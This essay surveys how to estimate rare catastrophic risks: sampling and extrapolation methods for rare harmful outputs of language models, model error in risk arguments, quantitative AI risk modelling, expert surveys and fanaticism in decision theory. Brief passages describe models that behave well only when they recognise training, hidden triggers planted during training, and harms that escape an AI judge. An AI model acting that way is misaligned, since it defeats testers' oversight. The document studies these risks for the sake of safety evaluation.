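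The method blends the scores that the two models give to each possible next token. A setting α controls the blend, with 0 for the less safe version and 1 for the original. In the experiments, once the compliance rate P was below about half, its logarithm fell in a roughly straight line as α rose:

log₁₀ P(α) ≈ A + Bα

If the blend complies 10 percent of the time when α is 0.6 and 1 percent of the time when it is 0.8, extending the line gives a rate of 0.1 percent for the original. A few hundred samples are enough to measure the first two rates, even when the original's rate is too low to measure with that many.

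Pernice and Aranguri tested their method on Qwen 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using 200 harmful requests. They selected the requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100 and tried to predict which of these it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples, and it did better than importance sampling.

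This result concerns how well a method ranks requests, not how accurately it estimates their probabilities. A method whose estimates were all ten times too high would get the same score. The comparison with importance sampling was also not entirely fair to the earlier work, because Pernice and Aranguri used the less safe version directly as the proposal model, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to make their estimates steadier.

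Pernice and Aranguri observed the straight line but have no theory to explain it, and they warn that it may not hold elsewhere. The pattern could break if the original model has a fault that the less safe version lacks. For example, the last stage of a model's training might teach it to misbehave in response to a rare phrase. Blends that were mostly the less safe version would show little of this behaviour, and a line through their results could miss it. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying the method to anything with a pass-or-fail result, including long conversations and entire testing systems, but they have tried it only on single requests to one small model.

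### Estimating rare inputs from inside a model

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has concentrated on rare inputs. It treats the model as a fixed calculation that always gives the same output for the same input, and asks how often a random input will lead to a specified kind of output. If M is the model, D the distribution of inputs, and C a rule that gives 1 for the unwanted outputs and 0 for all others, the problem is to estimate

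P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn at random from D

when this probability is too small to find by sampling.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simple version of this problem in three small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of a certain kind, such as English words or computer code, and the rare event was that a particular token got the highest score. This event was simple enough that they could find its true probability by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs. They selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

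One group of methods used importance sampling over inputs instead of outputs. The researchers searched for strings that made the target token more likely, then corrected for how rare those strings were. The other group used activation extrapolation, which does not require finding an example of the rare event. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fitted a distribution to it, and calculated how often activity from that distribution would produce the target token.

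Their best version of activation extrapolation splits each recording into two parts and assumes that the parts are independent. It can then combine any first part with any second part, so 65,000 recordings yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate can be badly wrong if the two parts tend to be extreme at the same time, as with the two safeguards in the invented grid.

Importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling. Of the two importance-sampling methods, the one that changes each token independently worked better on the smaller models, and the one that accounts for how tokens interact worked better on the larger ones.

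But Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. They did this partly because their way of scoring errors could not handle an estimate of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. Importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest events, so it gave an estimate of zero. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

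Parulekar and Liu also tested their own method, which approaches the rare event in stages. It begins with typical internal activity, keeps the examples that come closest to producing the target token, creates variations of them, and repeats. If one example in ten passes each stage, nine stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in a billion. The invented grid's catastrophe rate also comes from multiplying the chances of successive stages. The method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and some were far too low because the assumed distribution of internal activity did not match the real one.

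Which method is best depends on the cost of different errors. Wu and Hilton's formula for scoring an estimate q when the true probability is p is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

This formula gives 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. By this measure, activation extrapolation did better than Parulekar and Liu's method, because its errors were mostly overestimates. When they penalised both kinds of error about equally, their method did better on two of the three models and about as well on the third. A company might reasonably prefer overestimates when deciding whether to release a model, but perhaps not when deciding which of a thousand possible faults to investigate first, since false alarms would use up its staff's time.

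### When searching for an example is hopeless

Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation, even though it did worse in their comparison, because some rare events are too hard to find by searching. Their example is SHA-256, a standard formula that scrambles any input into a string of 256 binary digits. It isn't feasible to find an input that produces a chosen string, but if we treat the output as random, we can estimate that a random input has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing it.

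Suppose an AI model does something catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of catastrophe on any one input is then 10⁻¹⁸, so a computer testing a billion inputs a second would take about 32 years, on average, to find a case. But if researchers could identify the parts of the model that detect each condition, they could estimate each probability separately from a few million inputs and multiply the results.

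The estimate is accurate only if the understanding behind it is correct. If the three conditions always occurred together, the probability would be 1 in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Similarly, someone who treated a program's output as random would miss a fault that its author had deliberately programmed to occur on one particular input. A reliable method would have to detect such structure in the model's parameters rather than assume there is none.

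Wu and Hilton are particularly concerned about a model that recognises when it is in training and behaves well only then. Testers could estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour over a very broad distribution that gives at least a tiny probability to any input the model might encounter, rather than trying to imitate real use. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not satisfy it by accident, or almost any model would appear dangerous.

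Developers could also use a good estimate to help make models safer, by training a model to lower it. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond better to them. Training against an estimate that did not depend on finding such inputs could reduce risks that no search had discovered. However, training against an imperfect estimate might lower the estimate without making the bad behaviour rarer.

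The Center has since made its goal more specific with a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is, roughly, that for any neural network, some method can use the network's internal structure to estimate its average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. If this is true, understanding how a network works can always replace running it on random inputs. For rare events, where sampling usually gives an estimate of zero, understanding the network might give much better estimates.

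Researchers have made progress on networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Wu and colleagues for wide networks with random parameters. It calculates how the distribution of activity changes from one layer to the next without running the network on any examples, and it can be more accurate than sampling, including for some rare events. But random networks have not learned anything, so they have no learned rules or hidden triggers for a method to miss. The Center's white-box estimation challenge, also from 2026, continues this work. White-box methods can use a network's parameters and internal calculations as well as its outputs, but nobody has yet shown that they can estimate rare catastrophic behaviour in a large trained model.

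### Comparing the methods

The rarest events that researchers have checked are also the simplest.

| Method | What varies | Access needed | Rarest event checked | How it recognises a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the highest scores (Jones and colleagues) | Queries and answers | Token probabilities, or many sampled answers | Worst of 90,000 queries | A fixed sentence or key term |
| Importance sampling over answers (Angell and colleagues) | Answers to one query | Model parameters | About 1 in 10,000 answers | AI judge |
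| Logit Path Extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | Answers to one query | Token scores from the model and a less safe version | About 1 in 100,000 answers | AI judge |
| Input search and activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) | Inputs | Model parameters | About 1 in a billion inputs | An exact rule about one token |

Wu and Hilton could check probabilities of 1 in a billion because their models were tiny and a computer could recognise the target token instantly. Even then, an event that rare would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the value they treated as true was itself uncertain. Checking equally low rates of harmful answers from a large model would require billions of long answers and a judge to read them all.

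Outside evaluators usually cannot use methods that require inspecting a model's parameters, though the company that owns the model can. Two of the methods also require a less safe version of the model. For a highly capable system, that version would be dangerous if stolen. Jones and colleagues' method is the easiest for outsiders to use because it can work with sampled answers alone, although sampling is expensive.

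A judge can introduce errors that more sampling will not remove. If it wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 100,000, a true failure rate of 1 in a million will look like 11 in a million. If it misses half of all harmful answers at random, the estimate will be half the true rate, which matters little when other errors are much larger. But if it fails to recognise a whole category of harm, the estimate for that category will be zero. Angell and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable model might cause harm in ways a judge would not detect.

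These problems affect absolute estimates more than comparisons. If a company uses the same queries and the same judge on two versions of a model, many of the errors will affect both estimates in the same way. A hundredfold increase in the estimated rate would be a good reason to investigate before release, even if neither estimate was accurate.

### From a harmful answer to a catastrophe

All these experiments estimate the probability of an output, but a harmful output is usually only the first step towards harm. Dangerous instructions cause injury only if they are correct, someone decides to follow them and can get the materials, and nobody stops that person in time. A judge or a key term can show that a model complied with a request, but not how much its help would have contributed to harm, especially if the same information was already easy to find.

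Independence is also doubtful here, because a person who wants to cause harm may ask the same question repeatedly, reword it, and try another model. The rate per answer therefore understates the danger from such a person. It also overstates the danger from curious users, who will do nothing with the answer.

The gap is wider for AI agents, because whether an action is harmful may depend on the state of the world when the agent takes it. On the invented grid, an order to switch off a generator could be routine in spring and disastrous in a heatwave. A judge given only the text of the order could not distinguish the two cases. The judge would need an accurate simulation of the grid, including how operators and other agents would respond.

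Angell and colleagues explain how to extend importance sampling to conversations with several turns by multiplying the weights from each turn. Their experiments covered only single answers, from models that do not reason at length in writing before answering. Multiplying the weights could make the method unreliable for long tasks. If the weight at each step is either one half or two, the total weight after 20 steps can range from about one millionth to about one million, and a few samples could dominate the estimate.

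Estimates also need updating after release, because users and their queries change. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries and using it to forecast how much longer a model can run at low risk. An operator could then act when the highest probabilities began to rise, before any harmful output appeared. This would help with gradual changes, but a new kind of attack could raise the risk faster than the forecast could adjust.

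Even if these methods worked perfectly for the grid's agents, they would replace only the first of the three assumed figures, the chance that an action is a serious deviation. The other two, the chance that a deviation spreads and the chance that it then becomes a catastrophe, depend on power lines, safeguards and people. Engineers would have to estimate those from tests and models of the grid itself.

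## When the probability estimate itself may be wrong

Engineers who test and model the hypothetical power grid can calculate how often to expect a catastrophe, but they may make a mistake. For very rare events, the chance of a mistake is often much larger than the calculated probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to include this chance in the estimate.

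### Adding the chance of a flawed argument

Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The full probability also has to cover the case in which the argument is unsound:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Ord and colleagues imagine a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these chances gives 1 in a million, so the total probability is about 1,000 times the report's figure. Even if the report had said 1 in a trillion, the total would still be about 1 in a million.

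The true probability can be only slightly lower than an estimate of 1 in a billion, but it can be much higher. An estimate of 40 percent could as easily be too high as too low.

On the grid, the calculated probability of a catastrophe is 3.65 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or 1 in 2,740. This assumes that the monitor and the limiter miss deviations independently. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the assumption is wrong, and that the yearly risk is 10 percent if so. The total is

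0.99 × 3.65 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻³

or about 1 in 730. The expected yearly loss from catastrophes rises from $365 million to about $1.4 billion, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the possibility that the assumption is wrong.

The 10 percent figure is a guess, and a pessimistic one. Even if the two safeguards always failed together, the yearly risk would be only 3.6 percent. It would reach 10 percent only if spreading deviations also became catastrophes almost three times as often as the engineers think. The table shows how the yearly risk changes with both assumptions.

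| Yearly risk if the assumption is wrong | 0.1% chance that it is wrong | 1% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (safeguards share a tenth of their failures) | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 3.6% (safeguards always fail together) | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 250 |
| 10% | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 730 | 1 in 97 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 190 | 1 in 20 |

The total is imprecise, but it could be much further above the engineers' figure than below it. If the assumption has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the total could be at most 1 percent lower than their figure, even if a catastrophe were impossible when the assumption is wrong, but it could be up to 28 times higher.

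An independent review that found nine out of ten such flaws would move the grid from the table's middle column to the left one. At a 10 percent risk, this would lower the total from 1 in 730 to 1 in 2,200, while reducing the calculated probability to zero would lower it only to 1 in 1,000.

### How often experts make mistakes

Nobody has reliable statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues look at error rates in science and medicine. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers. A statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 or 2 percent of the time, although they know a patient's life may depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained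 errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

The 11 percent figure is probably too high for the formula, because it includes rounding errors, which rarely change a conclusion. In the formula, a flaw matters only if it makes the stated probability badly wrong. The raw retraction rate is probably too low, because many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. For a careful argument, a chance of a serious flaw between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 seems a reasonable starting point.

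Ord and colleagues also separate an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. If each part has a 99 percent chance of being good enough, given that the earlier parts are, the whole argument has about a 97 percent chance of being good enough. This separation helps because checking one part may not expose errors in the others. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. It is more than 100 times older. His estimate was too low partly because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat, and rechecking his arithmetic would not have revealed that problem.

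### The safety of particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, some people feared it could create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in its argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

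In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. When they corrected for this, they got a risk below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit. People often defend a true conclusion with a faulty argument, so P(X | not A) can be very small.

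The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, raised a similar fear about microscopic black holes. Physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano responded in 2008 with a layered argument. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped charged ones made by cosmic rays and survived. If they were stable and uncharged, they would either grow too slowly to matter or grow fast enough that those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

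Each layer matters only if the earlier ones fail. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, all three would fail 1 time in a million. But the layers share some physics and the same two authors, so the real chance is probably higher.

Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned one below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. A number that small has no practical meaning, because even a 1 in a trillion chance that the argument is flawed would be more than 10²⁸ times larger.

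Ord and colleagues calculated how low the risk from the collider would have to be for the experiment to be acceptable. If society tolerated an expected 1,000 deaths, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and called for more analysis.

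This seems too demanding. A flaw in the argument would not create a mechanism for destroying the Earth, and most flaws would leave the other layers intact. Still, a physicist who relies on that reply is making a judgement about P(X | not A), and Ord and colleagues are right that someone should state and defend that judgement.

### Two calculations about nuclear weapons

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could get hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and burn the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon concluded that this could not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report, a year after the first explosions. They calculated that at every temperature the air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it. They still recommended further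 work, because the argument was complex and the experimental data were poor.

According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the bomb if the chance of disaster had been more than about 3 in a million. Bethe later dismissed this story. But if that had been the limit, and the argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the physicists would have needed to be at least 99.7 percent sure that the bomb would not cause disaster even if the argument was flawed.

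Scientists at Los Alamos were right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but scientists from the same laboratory underestimated the energy of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1 March 1954. They expected the bomb to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, and it released the energy of 15 million. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. More than half of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, which the designers had expected to contribute almost nothing, but it split in the explosion and produced extra fuel for fusion. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model because the designers understood the relevant theory but left out an important reaction.

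Two cases are too few to give an error rate, but they show that expertise and high stakes don't guarantee a correct model. The designers of Castle Bravo needed a good estimate of the yield, so leaving out one reaction was enough to make the estimate badly wrong. The argument about the atmosphere only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains, and it used deliberately pessimistic assumptions, so its conclusion could hold despite some mistakes. Engineers who can't estimate a risk accurately may still be able to show that it is below some limit.

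### How researchers estimate AI risks

Nuclear engineers developed many of the methods that researchers now use to model AI risk. A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards to its causes. Suppose a deviation spreads on the grid if the monitor and the limiter both miss it, or if operators have switched both off for maintenance. For the "and", engineers multiply the chances that each device misses the deviation. If each chance is 1 in 100 and the two failures are independent, the result is 1 in 10,000. For the "or", they add the chance that both devices are off. If that is another 1 in 10,000, the total doubles. The tree also shows that maintenance could cause the accident by itself, while the other route needs two failures.

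An event tree works forwards from a first event, with a probability at each branch. The grid's sequence of deviation, spread and catastrophe is a simple example.

Some researchers describe how a catastrophe could happen without estimating its probability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), for example, maps routes to six kinds of catastrophe, including biological weapons and loss of control. Such a map can show where someone might intervene, but it gives little basis for comparing the routes.

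Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method for quantifying AI risks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For each kind, they estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They multiply these estimates to get the expected yearly damage.

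If 100 groups each made 10 attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeeded, and each success caused $2 million in damage, the expected damage would be $100 million a year. If AI raised all four factors by half, the expected damage would rise to about $506 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so an analyst who mistakenly doubled each factor would overestimate the damage by a factor of 16.

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers start from tests of how well models solve cybersecurity tasks. They ask experts what attackers could do with a model that can solve tasks of a given difficulty. The experts give ranges, discuss their disagreements and answer again. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then draws random values from these ranges thousands of times and calculates the damage each time. The result is a spread of possible damage instead of a single figure.

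Much of this process depends on judgement:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The AI model's score on test tasks | Measurement |
| Attacks and damage without AI | Incident records and case studies, with experts filling the gaps |
| How a higher score changes attackers' success | Judgement |
| How many more attacks people would attempt | Judgement |
| Whether the steps of an attack depend on each other | Usually an assumption of independence |
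| Which scenarios to include | Judgement |

Nine human experts gave estimates for only one of the nine kinds of attack. For the other eight, the researchers used language models in place of experts, and one person checked for implausible answers. When the two groups were compared, the language models gave similar probabilities to the humans but often much lower estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers. They were also more confident. The human experts disagreed with each other more about quantities than about probabilities, and more about harder tasks than easier ones.

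The results suggested that current AI increased the risk for seven of the nine kinds of attack. But Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet, and publish them so that other experts can pinpoint where they disagree.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes where such models fail. The assumption that steps are independent is again a weak point, because an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. An attack with five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, succeeds about 3 percent of the time if the steps are independent, but 50 percent of the time if a single skill determines whether they all succeed. Researchers can include such links in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that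 lead to it. But a model with 10 inputs has 45 pairs that might be linked, and researchers rarely have enough data to estimate the links.

Attackers also learn from failure. Touzet and colleagues point out that someone whose first 100 phishing messages fail will write the next one differently, so a model that treats every attempt as identical will underestimate the chance of eventual success. Most models describe a single moment, leave out how attackers and defenders respond to each other, and cover only some of the ways harm could happen. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest treating many estimates as lower bounds on the total risk, although errors in the inputs could still make a particular estimate too high.

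The most serious gap is that nobody has checked the models against real catastrophes, because none of the kind they describe has happened. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, records often don't show whether the attacker used AI. As more attackers use it, it will become harder to know how much damage they would have caused without it. Adding detail to a model can't make up for missing data, and may make its guesses seem better supported than they are.

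### What 272 experts expected

Saeri and colleagues asked experts about catastrophe more directly. In their Delphi study, the experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could then revise their answers. For each kind of risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. The catastrophic level began at, for example, 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

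The experts estimated the probability of catastrophe from each of 24 AI risks if organisations and governments took no extra measures. The average estimate was at least 10 percent for 18 of the risks. The highest was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons. The experts thought practical, cost-effective measures would reduce that figure to about 12 percent, but would not bring any risk below 5 percent.

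Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes behind the 18 figures are probably correlated, and some of the categories overlap. For example, a biological weapon designed with AI could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. It would therefore be a mistake to combine the figures as if they were independent, which would give at least an 85 percent chance of one or more catastrophes.

The choice of experts may have raised the estimates. Some participants nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. The researchers invited 826 people, directly or through other participants, and 163 of them took part. Experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about, and people may choose to study a risk because it worries them. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.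 Knowing a subject well may also not make someone good at forecasting. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do.

The wording also allows different readings. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some of the risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. An expert who added up five years of that damage would therefore reach more than half the new threshold even if nothing got worse. Another expert might have imagined a single disaster. For false information, a catastrophe could mean a worldwide breakdown of trust, which is much harder to recognise than a million deaths.

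The averages also don't show how much the experts disagreed, which was most about the most extreme outcomes. An average of 21.5 percent could mean that most experts gave answers close to 21.5, or that a fifth of them said 80 percent and the rest about 7. The study's 95 percent interval for that average, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, shows how much it might change with a different sample of similar experts, but the true probability could lie outside that range.

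Other panels have given much lower numbers, usually for worse events:

| Panel | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues' experts | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities | By 2030 | 21.5% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | AI kills at least 800 million people | By 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |
| Same tournament, AI experts | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
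| Same tournament, forecasters with strong records | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Human extinction or similarly severe loss of control | No fixed date | 5% or 10% (median) |

The researchers in the last row gave a median of 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question described the disaster. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took place before ChatGPT appeared, so its forecasts are old. Different thresholds must explain some of the gap between the first two rows, but the two groups in the tournament answered the same question about extinction and still differed by a factor of about eight.

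If the figures from Saeri and colleagues are even roughly right, these are not low-probability risks. A 10 percent chance over five years is about 2 percent a year, nearly 60 times the grid's calculated risk. Model error has a different effect at this level, because allowing for it can greatly lower a high estimate. Suppose there is an even chance that the experts' judgement is worthless and the true figure is 0.1 percent. Their 10 percent would drop to about 5 percent, which is still a serious risk. Someone who gave their figure only a 1 in 100 chance of being right would arrive at about 0.2 percent.

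### Can such probabilities guide policy?

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we can't reliably estimate the probability of human extinction from AI. Insurers can count past car accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI or of anything similar enough. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids using physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI and society. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason to trust an estimate based on that alone.

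A good forecasting record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate the probability of rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 100 independent events whose true probability is 1 in 10,000. Most likely none will happen. But there would be a 37 percent chance of that even if the forecaster were right, so the record would be poor evidence of the hundredfold error. Nobody could check a forecast of extinction after the event. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use such estimates to justify burdensome restrictions, and should prefer policies that make sense under a wide range of views about the risk.

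*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the use of rough probabilities by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching. Like people estimating the risks of AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. When doing nothing is also a choice, officials have to use expert judgements even if they are imprecise and disputed. The comparison is imperfect because the engineers had examined damaged seals from earlier flights, while nobody has such direct evidence about extinction by AI.

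Decisions imply probabilities, whether or not anyone states them. Suppose a power grid's operators refuse to pay $10 million a year for a review that might prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe. If they care only about expected loss, they are acting as if the review would reduce the yearly probability by less than 1 in 100,000. Stating that figure lets other people challenge it but doesn't make it any better supported. Officials can't avoid making judgements about probability, but this doesn't show that a survey average is a good one.

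Numbers can also make a claim easier to test. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage from cyberattacks. If yearly losses barely change, researchers have to revise the model. A warning that losses will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong. This advantage is greatest for frequent harms and disappears for extinction.

A decision often needs only a ranking of the options, which is the better reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Jackson and colleagues observe that two models may give very different estimates of yearly damage but still rank two safety measures in the same order by how much damage each would prevent. The shared ranking is less reassuring if both models rely on the same doubtful assumption.

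Suppose the grid's operators can afford only one of two measures. An independent review would halve the 1 percent chance that the safeguards share an undiscovered flaw. Stronger power lines would halve the calculated risk of 3.65 × 10⁻⁴ but would not help if such a flaw existed. If a flaw meant a 10 percent yearly risk, the review would lower the total risk by about 5 × 10⁻⁴ and the stronger lines by 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. The review remains the better choice as long as a flaw would mean a yearly risk above about 4 percent, so the operators can choose it without agreeing on whether that risk would be 10 or 50 percent.

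## How much weight a small chance of catastrophe should get

The comparison between an independent review and stronger power lines was based on the assumption that the grid's operators should care only about expected loss. A yearly chance of 3.65 × 10⁻⁴ of losing $1 trillion is then as bad as losing $365 million every year for certain, so the operators should be willing to pay up to $365 million a year to remove the risk, or up to $3.65 million a year to reduce it by 1%.

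Decision theorists, who study how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, call the general rule expected value theory. Under this theory, the best option is the one with the highest expected value, which extends expected loss to include gains.

Many people would accept this rule for the grid, but it gives the same answer if the probability is a billion times smaller and the loss a billion times larger. If gains and losses have no upper limit, a tiny chance of an extreme outcome can outweigh everything else, as in Weitzman's dismal theorem.

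### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates the problem with a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet. Pascal wants to maximise his expected number of happy days, and the money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers him extra days in return, and claims to have magical powers that can provide any finite number of them.

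Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion days, or 10¹⁸. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain of 100 days for a wallet worth one day, so Pascal hands it over.

Pascal could have avoided this by trusting larger promises less. He does this earlier in the dialogue, when the mugger offers him money. He thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times what is in his wallet, but a much lower chance of getting back 2,000 times that amount, because he doubts that the mugger is that rich. If he always considers a promise ten times larger to be at most a tenth as likely to be kept, making the promise larger never increases his expected gain.

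That reply is less useful when the stakes don't depend on someone's promise. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger warns one of Pascal's descendants that humanity will perish within a few years unless he obeys. This mugger is no more trustworthy than the first, but he didn't make up the number of people who would die, so the descendant can't dismiss the warning just because the number is large.

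### The argument for fanaticism

In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough good can outweigh any certain good. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it more exactly: for any probability above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* such that getting *V* with that probability is better than getting *v* for certain.

Wilkinson's main example is a donor with $2,000. One charity would certainly save somebody from malaria with the money. The other studies a way of running conscious minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future, and the donation has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Expected value theory favours the second charity even if the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is wrong, but argues that people who reject fanaticism have to accept something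 worse.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) explains why with another story. You are about to die and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only a thousandth, so each looks like a good deal.

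After 693 trades, the ticket is more likely to fail than to work. After 50,000, it is worth 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, so you will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that any way of ranking such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features:

- **Recklessness**, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. The last ticket really is better than the first.
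- **Timidity.** At some point, a tiny reduction in probability is so bad that no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for it.
- **Non-transitivity.** Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

Few decision theorists accept non-transitive preferences. Someone who has A but prefers B to A, C to B and A to C might pay a dollar for each trade and end up with A again, three dollars poorer. Most opponents of fanaticism therefore accept timidity.

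Timidity has its own problems. Suppose that a raffle ticket has a 1 in 10 chance of saving 1,000 lives. The prize is then changed so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 lives 99 percent of the time and 999 lives the other 1 percent. This looks like a clear improvement. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, a winning ticket saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives 99 percent of the time and nobody the other 1 percent. A timid theory can imply that this final raffle is no better than the original, in which case it also implies that at least one of the 1,000 apparent improvements was not an improvement.

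Wilkinson adds a dilemma about scale. Suppose a 1 in a million chance of saving any number of lives, however large, is never better than saving 1,000 for certain. If such a chance can still be better than saving one life for certain, then multiplying the number of lives in both options by 1,000 changes which is better, even though every life is worth the same. If it is never better than even the smallest certain good, there must be two almost identical probabilities between 1 in a million and 1 such that even a trivial benefit at the higher one is at least as good as an astronomical benefit at the lower.

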